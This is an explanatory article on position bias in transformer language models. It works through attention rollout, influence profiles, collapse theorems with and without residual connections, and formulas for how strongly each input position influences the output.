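# Predicting how strongly each input token influences a transformer's output

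## What an influence profile is

A transformer is the neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text split into tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Some parts of the text affect those probabilities more than others. Models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input than to its middle, which researchers call position bias. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer using a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages.

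Several research groups have tried to calculate this unevenness from how the network works. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026; later revised as *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*) does so from which positions can attend to which others, how strongly they attend, and how much of each token's own content passes through a layer unchanged. The result is an influence profile, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one per input position. Each number is that position's share of influence on the final position's output. For a three-token input, the profile (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) assigns half of the influence to the first token. Because the numbers are shares, two models can have the same profile even if one reacts far more to any change in its input.

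### The parts of a transformer

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "table" can enter a model whole or as "ta" and "ble" (Busigin and Pinter, 2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its input vector, and revises that list layer by layer. The current version of the list is the running state at that token's position. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token, so the influence profile concerns that position.

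Attention moves information between positions. In each layer, every position computes three vectors from its state: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies position i's query with position j's key to get a score for how much i should read from j. A function called softmax then turns all of position i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and position i takes in the values in those proportions. The attention matrix is the table of these weights for one layer, with one row for each reading position. If row 5 has 0.4 in column 2, position 5 draws 40% of what it takes in at that layer from position 2.

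In a language model, the causal mask restricts this reading to the position itself and earlier positions. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) explain in *Train Short, Test Long* that the mask is used so the model can make predictions at every position of a training text at once, each based only on what is to its left. In the matrix, every entry above the diagonal is zero. The first position can read only itself, and only the final position can read the entire input.

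Each layer adds the output of attention to a position's existing state. The residual connection carries the old state past the layer, so a token's content can travel through the whole network at its own position without attention. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, argued that tracing information by attention weights alone misses this path. A layer also contains a feed-forward block, which transforms each state separately, without moving information between positions. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave this block out of their model.

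Most transformers run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and each head has its own attention matrix. Herasimchyk and colleagues take the plain average of these matrices to get one per layer. This is convenient, but heads can differ a great deal in what they contribute. Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2 7B on pairs of words split into pieces, where the model reassembled one word well and the other badly. Copying the attention output of a single early layer from the good run into the bad one closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. Copying just three of that layer's heads closed 39% of it.

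Attention also needs a way to account for distance. ALiBi, introduced by Press and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each score equal to the distance between the two positions times a slope. The designers fix each head's slope before training. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, each half the previous one. For a token ten positions back, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts the weight to less than a hundredth of its unpenalized value (before the row is rescaled to sum to 1). The head with the flattest slope subtracts about 0.04, which hardly changes the weight. Some heads therefore draw on little beyond the nearest few tokens, while others draw on tokens much further back.

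RoPE, short for rotary positional encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. When the layer multiplies a rotated query with a rotated key, position affects the score only through the difference between their angles. *Translution* (2025) summarises the method as using only relative distance. The effect of position is much harder to isolate in RoPE than in ALiBi, because RoPE rotates vectors that already carry content, while ALiBi's penalty is a separate term that doesn't depend on the words. Both schemes change how strongly one position attends to another, but they add no explicit mark of position to the values.

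### Attention in one layer and influence through all of them

While a model processes a fixed input, information moves between positions only through attention. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes one further channel during text generation, when each token the model produces becomes part of the next input. Within a single prediction, an earlier token can affect the final position only through attention, either directly in some layer or through other positions in between over several layers.

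Suppose a text contains the consecutive tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and much later ends with "w" again. Models often correctly predict "ax" next. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each state, so the state at "ax" records that "w" came before it. In a later layer, a head at the final "w" attends to the state with that record and raises the probability of "ax" as the next token. The first "w" influences the prediction even though the head attends to "ax", because if a different token had come before "ax", the state there would lack the information the head matches on.

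Busigin and Pinter measured how much influence travels indirectly, through intermediate tokens, inside single words. They split words that the model knows as one token into several pieces, then compared pairs that differed only in the first piece, such as "anticipation" and "participation". In the run where the model had reassembled the word well, they replaced the states at the middle pieces with those from the other run. Since the middle pieces were identical in both words, any damage at the last piece had to come from what the middle ones had picked up earlier through attention. The score was the similarity between the last piece's state and the model's state for the unsplit word. It fell by at most 9% for words of three pieces and 21% for words of five. Replacing all the middle states together lowered the score by more than the sum of the separate replacements (1.6 times as much in five-piece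 words), so the middle pieces can partly make up for one another's loss.

These distances are only a few tokens, and copying is not a general rule over longer stretches. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending* (2026) reports an experiment in which the position about to produce a name could attend to the words around the name but not to the name's own tokens. If those words had stored the name in their states, the model should still have been able to copy it some of the time. It generally could not, except where a description was closely associated with the entity. Yet the surrounding words' attention to the name did affect whether later positions could copy it. The surrounding words seem to help a later position extract the name without storing it themselves. This is a difficulty for any theory built on attention weights, because a large weight shows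 that information could have moved between two positions but not what information moved.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the indirect routes. From the second layer on, positions attend to states in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens, so an early token can influence the final position both directly and through every token in between.

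An entry in an attention matrix describes a single layer. It gives the proportion that one position takes from another's state, whatever that state contains by then. Predicted influence covers all the layers. Researchers calculate it by multiplying one matrix per layer, a method known as rollout, which counts indirect routes as well as direct ones. Measured influence requires no theory of attention. Researchers run the model, change one token's input vector slightly or blank it out, and record how much the output changes.

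Abnar and Zuidema showed that the attention weights of a single layer can be a poor substitute for measured influence. They trained a small six-layer transformer to decide whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking by attention weight. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last over 2,000 sentences, but varied widely between sentences. In the upper layers the weights were nearly uniform, probably because the states had become so mixed that many of them carried similar information. The figures do not transfer to language models, because this network had no causal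 mask and gave its answer from a special summary token, but the mixing that makes single-layer weights misleading occurs in both.

To test an influence theory, researchers first build a matrix for each layer, using the architecture and, where needed, quantities recorded from a trained model. They multiply the matrices and take the last row as the predicted profile. Then they measure influence in the trained model, compare the two profiles, and judge how strongly any agreement supports the theory. They must not use the measured influence to build the matrices, or the comparison would be circular. Herasimchyk and colleagues use neither of their two influence measures to build their main predictions.

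### One prompt and the average over many

The verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because "key" is singular. Abnar and Zuidema use this phrase to show that some tokens make the correct prediction more likely, while others, such as "cabinets", which is plural and closer to the verb, make it less likely. The influence of the second and fifth tokens depends on what those tokens are, so the profile changes when other words take their places.

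In the first version of their paper, Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence profiles over 1,000 prompts from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. Any given position holds a different word in nearly every prompt, so averaging largely removes the effects of particular words and leaves the part of influence that varies with position. But the average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose three prompts have three tokens each, and in each prompt one token has 80% of the influence and the others have 10% each. If the dominant token is first in one prompt, second in another and third in the last, the average profile is flat and matches none of the three. A theory that predicts the average may therefore not help find the token that mattered in a particular prompt.

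Herasimchyk and colleagues average the raw measurements before converting them into shares, so prompts where the output is highly sensitive to the input count for more than prompts where it barely responds.

An effect of position may come from the training data as well as from the architecture. Documents have a typical order, and a model trained on them may learn to rely on openings because openings tend to be informative. The researchers MIT News interviewed name both training data and the design of the network as causes of position bias. But Herasimchyk and colleagues point to work by Rahimi and colleagues (2026), who found that position biases persist when the words of the input are scrambled. This makes it unlikely that the meaning of the particular text produces the biases. They could still have been learned in training, since scrambling the input doesn't change the trained weights.

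### Primacy, recency and the U-shape

Primacy means that the earliest positions have greater influence, and recency means that the latest ones do. A simple way to measure them is to add up the shares of influence at each end of the input. In one experiment, Herasimchyk and colleagues added up the shares for the first 26 and the last 26 positions. A profile with both primacy and recency has high ends and a low middle, and researchers call it U-shaped.

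The revised version of the theory gives "U-shaped" two exact meanings. Endpoint elevation requires that the first and last positions each exceed the average of all the positions between them. Block U-shape requires a division of the input into a beginning, a middle and an end, where the average share per position is higher in both outer blocks than in the middle one. Neither definition requires a smooth curve or a single lowest point. The profile (0.30, 0.01, 0.17, 0.17, 0.01, 0.34) has endpoint elevation because its first and last values are both far above 0.09, the average of the other four. Divided into blocks of two, however, it averages 0.155 at the beginning and 0.17 in the middle, so it is not U-shaped for that division.

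A U-shaped influence profile resembles the finding that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context, but influence is not the same as success at a task.

The causal mask doesn't guarantee a U-shape either. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a counterexample with three positions, in a simplified model that uses the same attention matrix throughout. The second position gives 99% of its attention to itself and 1% to the first. The third gives 98% to the second and 1% each to the first and itself. The matrix respects the mask, every permitted weight is positive, and attention is never weighted further towards the beginning at later positions than at earlier ones, as the theory assumes elsewhere. If the layers' shares for attention, rather than the residual connection, add up to 2, the profile is roughly (0.02, 0.84, 0.14), with most of the influence at the middle position.

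## Multiplying attention matrices to get a prediction

Rollout treats each layer as a mixing step. A position leaves the layer with a blend of the state it already had, which arrives over the residual connection, and the states it reads through attention. The attention weight of the layer, written λ, is the share of this blend that comes from attention. The layer's mixing matrix is

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

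where A is the layer's attention matrix and I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The identity matrix describes a position that keeps its own state and takes in nothing from the others. At λ = 0 the layer moves no information between positions, and at λ = 1 nothing travels over the residual connection. For any λ in between, the rows of R still sum to 1 and the entries above the diagonal are still zero.

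For a network with L layers, the prediction comes from the product

P = R_L × … × R_2 × R_1

with the last layer on the left. The entry in row i and column j is the predicted share of token j in the state at position i after all L layers. The last row of P is the predicted influence profile.

This calculation tracks only proportions. A real layer also uses a value matrix to turn each state into a value vector, and the contributions from different positions can reinforce or cancel one another. Rollout also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a token in a real model would change them too.

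### Three tokens and two layers

For example, with three input tokens and uniform causal attention, each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position, so the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With λ = 1/2, the rows of R are (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

After one layer, the last row of R is already a profile, and it gives two thirds of the influence to the final token. For two layers, the last row of the second layer's matrix supplies the weights for averaging the three rows of the first layer's matrix:

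1/6 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/6 × (1/4, 3/4, 0) + 2/3 × (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) = (0.319, 0.236, 0.444)

Without the residual connection (λ = 1), the same calculation gives (0.611, 0.278, 0.111). The first token has more than half the influence after only two layers, even though the final position attends to all three tokens equally.

Abnar and Zuidema introduced rollout in 2020 and fixed λ at 1/2 in every layer. A layer adds the attention output to the old state, which amounts to multiplying the states by A + I. The rows of A + I sum to 2, so they halved the matrix to make each row sum to 1. The value 1/2 comes from this rescaling, not from measuring the attention output against the old state, and the two can differ greatly in size.

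In Abnar and Zuidema's test on singular and plural verbs, rollout over all six layers had an average Spearman correlation of 0.71 with blank-out influence, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. Their network had no causal mask. They warned that with one, rollout would be biased towards the first tokens, and advised correcting for how many positions each position can attend to. The later theories don't correct for this bias because it is part of what they are meant to explain.

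### Adding up the routes

Multiplying the attention matrices adds up the weights of all the routes information can take from an input token to the final position. A route specifies which position holds the information after each layer, and its weight is the product of the matrix entries along the way. Abnar and Zuidema interpret each entry as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, so a route's weight is the proportion that reaches the end of the route. The sum of these weights over all routes from a token is that token's share of the influence.

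In the example with two layers and λ = 1, the first token has three routes to the final position. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, with weight 1 × 1/3. It can move to position 2 and then to position 3, with weight 1/2 × 1/3. Or it can move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there, with weight 1/3 × 1/3. These weights add up to 11/18, or about 0.611. The second token has two routes, with weights 1/6 and 1/9, and the final token has one, with weight 1/9.

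Because of the causal mask, a route over distance d in L layers consists of L forward jumps, some possibly of length zero, that add up to d. The number of ways to choose them is

C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of picking b things out of a. Wu and colleagues use this count in their analysis of distance penalties. With ten layers, the first of three tokens has 55 routes to the final position, the second has 10 and the last has 1. With twelve layers, a token ten positions back has 352,716 routes, and a token a hundred positions back has about 470 trillion.

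A token's share depends on the weights of its routes as well as their number. A residual connection gives a lot of weight to the single route on which the final token stays in place. At λ = 1/2, that route has a weight of 0.444 after two layers, more than the combined weight of all three routes from the first token.

The first token also has an advantage that the count leaves out, which we can see by following a random walk backwards through the layers. The walk starts at the final position after the last layer, and at each layer it moves to a position chosen with the probabilities in the row of R for its current position. The influence profile gives the probability that the walk ends at each token. Each move either stays put or goes to an earlier position, so a walk that reaches position 1 never leaves. Every other position loses some probability to earlier ones at each layer.

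### Total mixing and depth

The distance such a walk covers depends on the number of layers and how often it moves. The total mixing τ, which is the sum of λ over all layers, combines the two. The table gives the profile for three tokens under uniform attention with the same λ in every layer.

| Layers | λ | τ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
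| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.542 | 0.219 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |

Increasing the number of layers from 2 to 100 while keeping the total mixing at 1 barely changes the profile. A deep network whose layers each mix a little can therefore have nearly the same profile as a shallow one whose layers mix a lot. With the number of layers fixed at ten, raising λ from 0.1 to 1/2 triples the first token's share and almost removes the last token's.

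Total mixing only approximates the full calculation. At τ = 2, two layers with λ = 1 leave the final token 0.111, while ten layers with λ = 0.2 leave it 0.239. The results differ because a layer with λ = 1 removes the residual connection entirely, which no number of layers with smaller λ does. The approximation improves as each λ gets smaller, and closed formulas for the profile start from it.

### Collapse without residual connections

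Wu and colleagues proved that as the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share of the profile approaches 1 at every position, whatever the text contains, an effect researchers call collapse. In their model, each layer replaces a position's state with the attention-weighted average of the states it reads, multiplied by a value matrix. There is no residual connection, so λ = 1 throughout.

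The proof requires every permitted attention weight to stay above some fixed positive number ε in every layer. Softmax always gives positive weights, but they could approach zero with depth. Wu and colleagues rule this out with two assumptions. First, the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer. Second, the product of all the value matrices up to any given layer also stays below a fixed size, which keeps the states from growing without limit. Together, these assumptions limit the size of the queries and keys, and therefore of the attention scores, so the softmax weights have a positive minimum.

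The rest of the argument follows any single token j other than the first. Because of the causal mask, only position j and later positions can contain anything from token j. Suppose its share is at most s at each of these positions after some number of layers. In the next layer, each of them gives at least ε of its attention to each of the j − 1 positions before j, which contain nothing from token j. This leaves at most 1 − (j − 1)ε of its attention for positions that do. The new share is at most (1 − (j − 1)ε)s, so the bound shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every layer, and the first token gains whatever share the others lose.

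Under uniform attention over three tokens, the smallest permitted weight is 1/3, so the bound on token 2 falls by a third with each layer. After ten layers at λ = 1, the profile is (0.998, 0.002, 0.00002). The bound on token 2 is then 0.017, about nine times its actual share.

Restricting how far back each position can read slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. With a sliding window, each position reads only the most recent w positions, so the first token needs several layers to influence the end of a long input (eight layers for 1,025 tokens and a window of 129). Its share of the influence still approaches 100% as layers are added. With a prefix mask, the first K tokens can all read one another and every later position can read them. Influence then collapses onto those K tokens, and each keeps a positive share. Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, which are positions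 that draw large attention weights regardless of their meaning. Gu and colleagues had found that sinks form at the first token under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. This match suggests a connection but doesn't establish one, because attention sinks are a feature of weights within layers, while the theorem concerns the product across layers.

Wu and colleagues also studied what happens at a fixed depth when attention includes an ALiBi penalty with slope m. Every route over distance d carries the same total penalty, because its jumps add up to d. The weight of each route falls with distance as e^(−md), while the number of routes rises. They show that the share at distance d is proportional, up to constant factors, to

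C(d + L − 1, L − 1) × e^(−md)

This curve peaks at a distance of about (L − 1)/(e^m − 1). With 32 layers and a slope of 1/2, the peak is about 48 tokens back. With a slope of 1/256, it is about 7,900 tokens back, so in an input of 2,048 tokens the curve rises all the way back to the first token. A steeper penalty therefore favours later tokens, and additional layers favour earlier ones. The constant factors can grow with the number of layers, so the formula is better for showing this trade-off than for locating the peak in a given model. For RoPE, they found the same trade-off with a much weaker decay, assuming for simplicity that the model uses only the components that rotate most slowly.

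To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues trained small networks of attention layers, with one head per layer, followed by a classifier. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to output the label of an item from the same class as the query. In the training data, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. In the test data, two identical items had different positions and labels, and the researchers swapped which label was correct. They used the difference in accuracy between the two versions to measure the network's bias toward one position over the other.

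Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward earlier positions, with or without a position scheme. Both a distance penalty and RoPE weakened this bias, and the distance penalty weakened it more. These results match the predicted directions. But the experiment measured accuracy at retrieving a label, not influence on the output, and its sequences of eight labelled items were much shorter than a document of thousands of tokens.

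In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data that placed the matching item at either the beginning or the end. Networks with RoPE or fixed position vectors then did best at both ends and worse in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end, so it did not show this U-shape. The dip in the middle also depended on the training data, and did not appear when the data favoured no position or only one.

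Trained language models don't show the collapse that the theorem predicts. In their measured profiles, tokens after the first keep substantial influence, even in networks with dozens of layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues credit the earlier paper with identifying this mismatch as an open problem, and they trace it to the theorem's omission of residual connections. The proof is sound, but it describes a network in which a position cannot keep its own state, and almost no transformer works that way.

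### How the mask, residual connections and position schemes move influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues bring back the residual connection by letting λ vary between layers. Before turning to infinite depth, they ask which way each part of the architecture moves influence in a network with a fixed number of layers. Their answer assumes that the attention matrices have a property they call stochastic monotonicity. For any two positions and any cutoff k, the earlier position must give at least as large a share of its attention to the first k tokens as the later position does.

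Uniform attention satisfies the assumption, because position 2 puts half its attention on the first token and position 3 puts a third. ALiBi also satisfies it when the words have no effect on the scores. In that case, moving the reading position one step later lowers the weights on all existing positions by the same factor and adds a weight for the new position, so the first k tokens get a smaller share of the total.

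Individual heads can violate the assumption. The head that completes "wax" by attending to a distant "ax" may give most of its attention to the far past, while an earlier position attends mainly to itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore apply the assumption to attention matrices averaged over heads and many prompts. They checked it for every pair of positions and every cutoff, and found violations in at most one case per million. Those violations averaged about 0.000002 of the attention. The averaged matrices are thus extremely close to monotone, but the resulting propositions describe average profiles and don't carry over to a single prompt.

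The causal mask produces a drift towards primacy. Adding a layer on top of the network never lowers the combined share of the first k tokens in the final position's state, for any k. After one layer of the example at λ = 1/2, the first token's share is 1 at position 1, 1/4 at position 2 and 1/6 at position 3. With monotone matrices, these shares never increase from one position to the next, however many layers the network has, so the final position has the lowest share. The next layer averages the final position's share with the larger shares at earlier positions, using the attention weights, so the final position's share cannot fall. In the example, it rises from 0.167 to 0.319.

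This result applies to the first k tokens together, not to each one separately. In the example, the second token's share rises from 0.167 to 0.236 with the second layer, then falls to 0.078 by the tenth as influence shifts to the first token.

Residual connections shift influence towards more recent tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues compare two networks with the same attention matrices, where one has a smaller or equal λ in every layer. For every k, that network gives the first k tokens a smaller or equal share of the influence. Lowering λ moves weight from the positions that attention reads to the reading position itself, which is the latest one the causal mask allows, so each row of the mixing matrix shifts towards later positions. This result also requires monotonicity, because without it a shift towards a later position in one layer could give more weight to an earlier token through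 the layers below. In the two-layer example, lowering λ from 1 to 1/2 cuts the first token's share from 0.611 to 0.319 and raises the last token's from 0.111 to 0.444.

A position scheme also produces a drift towards recency if the term it adds to the attention score never decreases with position. The proof gradually increases this term from zero. As it grows, the first k positions have a smaller term on average than the rest, so softmax moves weight away from them. Every row then shifts towards later positions, and monotonicity carries the shift through the remaining layers. ALiBi meets the condition, but the proposition doesn't cover RoPE because it has no separate position term.

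Suppose the penalty in the three-token example halves the weight with each step back. The second row of A becomes (1/3, 2/3, 0) and the third becomes (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). With two layers and λ = 1/2, the profile changes from (0.319, 0.236, 0.444) to (0.151, 0.231, 0.617).

The first version of the paper also had a proposition about content, which assumed that the words affect average attention scores only by adding one constant to every score and a second constant to each position's score for itself. If the second constant is positive in every layer, influence shifts towards recent tokens, because a position that attends more to itself attends less to the positions before it. A negative second constant has the opposite effect.

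All of these propositions compare one network with another. They establish which direction influence moves when one part changes, but not how far it moves or where opposing drifts balance.

### When residual connections prevent collapse

Herasimchyk and colleagues drop the monotonicity assumption for infinite depth and return to a setting close to that of Wu and colleagues. If the total mixing stays finite as the number of layers goes to infinity, every position keeps a positive share of its own token and there is no collapse. If the total mixing grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 1, as it does without residual connections.

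The proof for finite total mixing uses only the route on which a token stays at its own position in every layer. Each layer keeps at least 1 − (1 − ε)λ of the weight on that route, because the position retains 1 − λ through the residual connection and gives at least ε of its attention to itself. When the λ values have a finite sum, the product of these factors over infinitely many layers is positive, and the token's share can't fall below it.

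For infinite total mixing, the earlier proof needs only a small change. A position now gives at least λε, rather than ε, to each position before j. The greatest share that token j has at any position therefore shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − (j − 1)ελ in each layer. Multiplying the factors gives an upper bound of

exp(−(j − 1)ετ)

on the share of token j, for every token but the first. As τ grows without limit, the bound goes to zero. Setting λ = 1 in every layer recovers the theorem of Wu and colleagues.

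The three-token example shows both outcomes. If λ is 1/2 in the first layer and halves with each further layer, the total mixing approaches 1 and the profile settles at (0.313, 0.219, 0.468). If λ is instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it also shrinks towards zero, but the total mixing grows without limit and the first token's share approaches 100%. This happens slowly. After 1,000 layers, the total mixing is only about 6.5 and the first token's share is 94%.

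Infinite total mixing forces collapse only if attention to the first token doesn't fade away. The revised version includes a two-token case with λ = 1 in every layer, where the second position's attention to the first is 1/4 in one layer, 1/8 in the next, then 1/16 and so on. The total mixing is infinite, but the second token keeps about 58% of the influence. Bounded attention scores exclude this case because they keep every weight above the same ε.

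Residual connections make it harder to guarantee that the scores stay bounded. The first version of Herasimchyk and colleagues' paper reused the earlier assumption that the product of all the value matrices stays bounded. That assumption is enough when all content passes through every value matrix. But residual connections let content skip some of the value matrices, so bounding the full product no longer bounds the states.

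A network with one token and a one-number state shows the problem. Suppose the value matrix multiplies by 2 in odd layers and by 1/2 in even layers, so the complete product never exceeds 2. With λ = 1/2, an odd layer multiplies the state by 1/2 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5, and an even layer by 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. Each pair of layers makes the state 12.5% larger, so after 100 layers it has grown about 360-fold. If states can grow like this, so can the attention scores, and the smallest attention weight may approach zero. The revised version replaces the assumption on the value matrices.

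### How far the theorems reach

A residual connection prevents collapse only if λ shrinks with depth fast enough for its sum over layers to converge. Any constant positive λ, however small, sums to infinity over infinitely many layers, so fixed rollout with λ = 1/2 collapses in the limit just as attention-only rollout does. A network with λ = 0.01 in every layer would also collapse.

A real network has a fixed number of layers, so we can't tell whether its sum would converge. A model with 70 layers has a finite total mixing whatever its λ values are, and those values don't determine what a 71st layer would do. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that λ falls with depth in most of the models in the first version of their paper, but this doesn't rule out collapse, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on also falls and leads to collapse. The dichotomy shows that depth alone doesn't have to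 lead to collapse, but it doesn't explain why a particular trained model has its λ profile.

The bound exp(−(j − 1)ετ) also applies at finite depth, but it is too loose to be useful. For an input of 256 tokens and a 36-layer model with λ = 1/2, the total mixing τ is 18. The final position divides its attention among 256 tokens, so ε can be at most 1/256. With that value, the bound on token 2's share is 0.93. Getting it below 1% would take a total mixing of about 1,180, and therefore at least that many layers. The bound is tighter for later tokens, but ε is 1/256 only if the final position attends uniformly. If the smallest attention weight is a hundredth of that, the bound is 0.84 even for the last token.

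The actual profile can be far more extreme than the bound suggests. Under uniform attention, the average position that position i reads from is (i + 1)/2, so each reading halves the average distance to the first token. With λ = 1/2, a layer reduces this distance by a quarter. After 36 layers, the average distance has fallen from 255 to 255 × 0.75^36, or about 0.008. The tokens after the first then have less than 1% of the influence combined, although the bound excludes almost nothing at this depth. Predicting a real model's profile therefore requires multiplying its attention matrices.

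The drift propositions don't prove that causal transformers have a U-shaped position bias at finite depth, although the abstract of the first version claimed a proof. A force towards the beginning and another towards the end don't guarantee that both ends finish above the middle. The three-token counterexample peaks in the middle, even though its attention matrix is monotone and the propositions about the mask and the residual connection therefore apply fully to it.

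The middle token has the most influence there because the final position attends almost entirely to the second, and the second attends almost entirely to itself. With λ = 0.1 in every layer, the final token has the largest share for the first six layers, the middle token has it from the seventh layer to the 692nd, and the first token has it after that. The mask moves influence towards earlier positions throughout, as the proposition implies, and the collapse theorem is correct about the limit. But in a language model of any current depth above six layers, the peak would be in the middle. Whether a U-shape appears depends on the attention weights and the amount of mixing, so the theory can predict one only once these are specified.

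## Predicting the profile of an untrained model

Before training, a transformer's weights are random and its attention is close to uniform, so there is no need to measure its attention matrices. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) uses this starting point to derive a formula for the influence profile. The formula depends on the number of layers H, the number of tokens L and the attention weight λ, which Chowdhury writes as α and keeps the same in every layer. Chowdhury also argues that the U-shape exists before training. In this view, theories that take λ from trained models are partly circular.

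### Why attention starts out nearly uniform

In an untrained network, the query and key matrices contain independent random numbers that average zero. Queries and keys therefore have no systematic relation, and their scores are as likely to be negative as positive. If every score were exactly zero, attention would be uniform, as in the three-token example, and row i of the attention matrix would have weights of 1/i. Mathematicians call this the Cesàro matrix.

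Under the usual scaling of random weights, attention scores stay about the same size as the query and key vectors get more entries, although Chowdhury argues that they approach zero. The typical product of a query and a key grows with the square root of the number of entries, and the layer divides by that square root. In a network whose states have 896 numbers and whose random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 (a common choice), a typical score is about 0.36 above or below zero, which raises an attention weight by about 40% or lowers it by about 30%. These deviations favour neither early nor late positions, and they largely average out over many heads and positions. Uniform attention therefore describes an untrained network well on average, but not its individual attention weights.

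Rollout leaves out a token's effect on the attention weights. Chowdhury also argues that, in a wide untrained network, this effect is small compared with the token's direct effect through the value vector.

In an untrained model, RoPE changes individual attention weights but not their average at any distance. A random query is equally likely to point in any direction, and rotating it doesn't change that. The score between a rotated query and a rotated key therefore has the same distribution as it would without RoPE, whatever the distance between their positions.

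The argument fails for ALiBi, whose penalty doesn't depend on the queries and keys. In an untrained head with slope 1/2, the five most recent tokens receive about 92% of the attention in a long input. Chowdhury still lists ALiBi among the methods that address the wrong cause of weak performance in the middle of the input, but doesn't test a network that uses it.

### The profile without residual connections

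For attention alone (α = 1), Chowdhury proves an exact formula for the share of token j after H layers:

C(L − 1, j − 1) × Σ (−1)^(m−j) × C(L − j, m − j) / m^H

where the sum runs over m from j to L. For the first of three tokens and two layers, this is 1 − 2/4 + 1/9 = 0.611, the same value as the matrix product gave earlier.

For long inputs, a simpler version replaces the position j with the fraction x = j/L, so that x = 0.5 is the middle, and replaces the shares with a density, where 1 is the average share. After one layer, the final position weights every token equally, so the density is 1 everywhere.

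With two layers, the final position reads equally from every position z, and position z has itself read equally from everything up to z. Position z therefore spreads its share over a stretch of length z, with density 1/z. A token at x receives a contribution from every z between x and 1, and these contributions add up to the integral of 1/z from x to 1, which is ln(1/x). Repeating the step for each further layer gives

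ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With three layers, the density is 10.6 at 1% of the way into the input, 0.24 in the middle, and zero at the end.

The random walk from the previous section explains why depth has such a strong effect. Under uniform attention, each layer multiplies the walk's position by a random fraction between 0 and 1. The logarithm of this fraction averages −1, so after H layers the walk's position is typically about e^(−H) times the sequence length. With 24 layers, this is far less than the width of one token in a 2,048-token input. The first token then has 99.99% of the influence, and the density in the middle is about 8 × 10⁻²⁷.

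Chowdhury calls the middle of the context a "dead zone", where influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!. That is accurate for this formula, but a network without residual connections has no recency bias either. The formula describes a special case, uniform attention, of the collapse that Wu and colleagues proved.

### Adding the residual connection

With a residual connection, the walk takes an attention step in each layer with probability α and otherwise stays where it is. The number of attention steps in H layers then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in H tosses of a biased coin. Chowdhury weights the densities for each possible number of steps by its probability:

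ρ(x) = (1 − α)^H δ(1 − x) + Σ C(H, r) α^r (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

where r, the number of attention steps, runs from 1 to H. The first term is a spike at the last token. It has mass (1 − α)^H, the probability that the walk never moves.

For any fixed α, the spike in the formula shrinks exponentially with depth, whereas Chowdhury describes it as having a size of order 1, regardless of depth. The middle isn't factorially small in general either, although Chowdhury describes it that way. The factorial 1/(H − 1)! appears only in the term for walks that take an attention step in every layer, and walks with one or two attention steps contribute far more to the middle. The formula gives the following values for 24 layers and 2,048 tokens.

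| α | Last token's share | Density just before the last token | Density in the middle | Average distance of influence from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 54% of the input |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 29% of the input |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% of the input |

At α = 0.05, a token in the middle of the input has more than half the average share of influence. Walks with exactly one attention step contribute 0.37 times the average share, because a single step from the last token is equally likely to land on any token in the input. The last token has 29% of the influence, and the first has about 0.4%, which is nine times the average share.

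At α = 1/2, the formula is Abnar and Zuidema's fixed rollout with uniform attention. The first few tokens have almost all the influence. The last token's share is scarcely larger than the 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ share of a single token in the middle, so this profile lacks the endpoint elevation that Herasimchyk and colleagues define in their revised theory.

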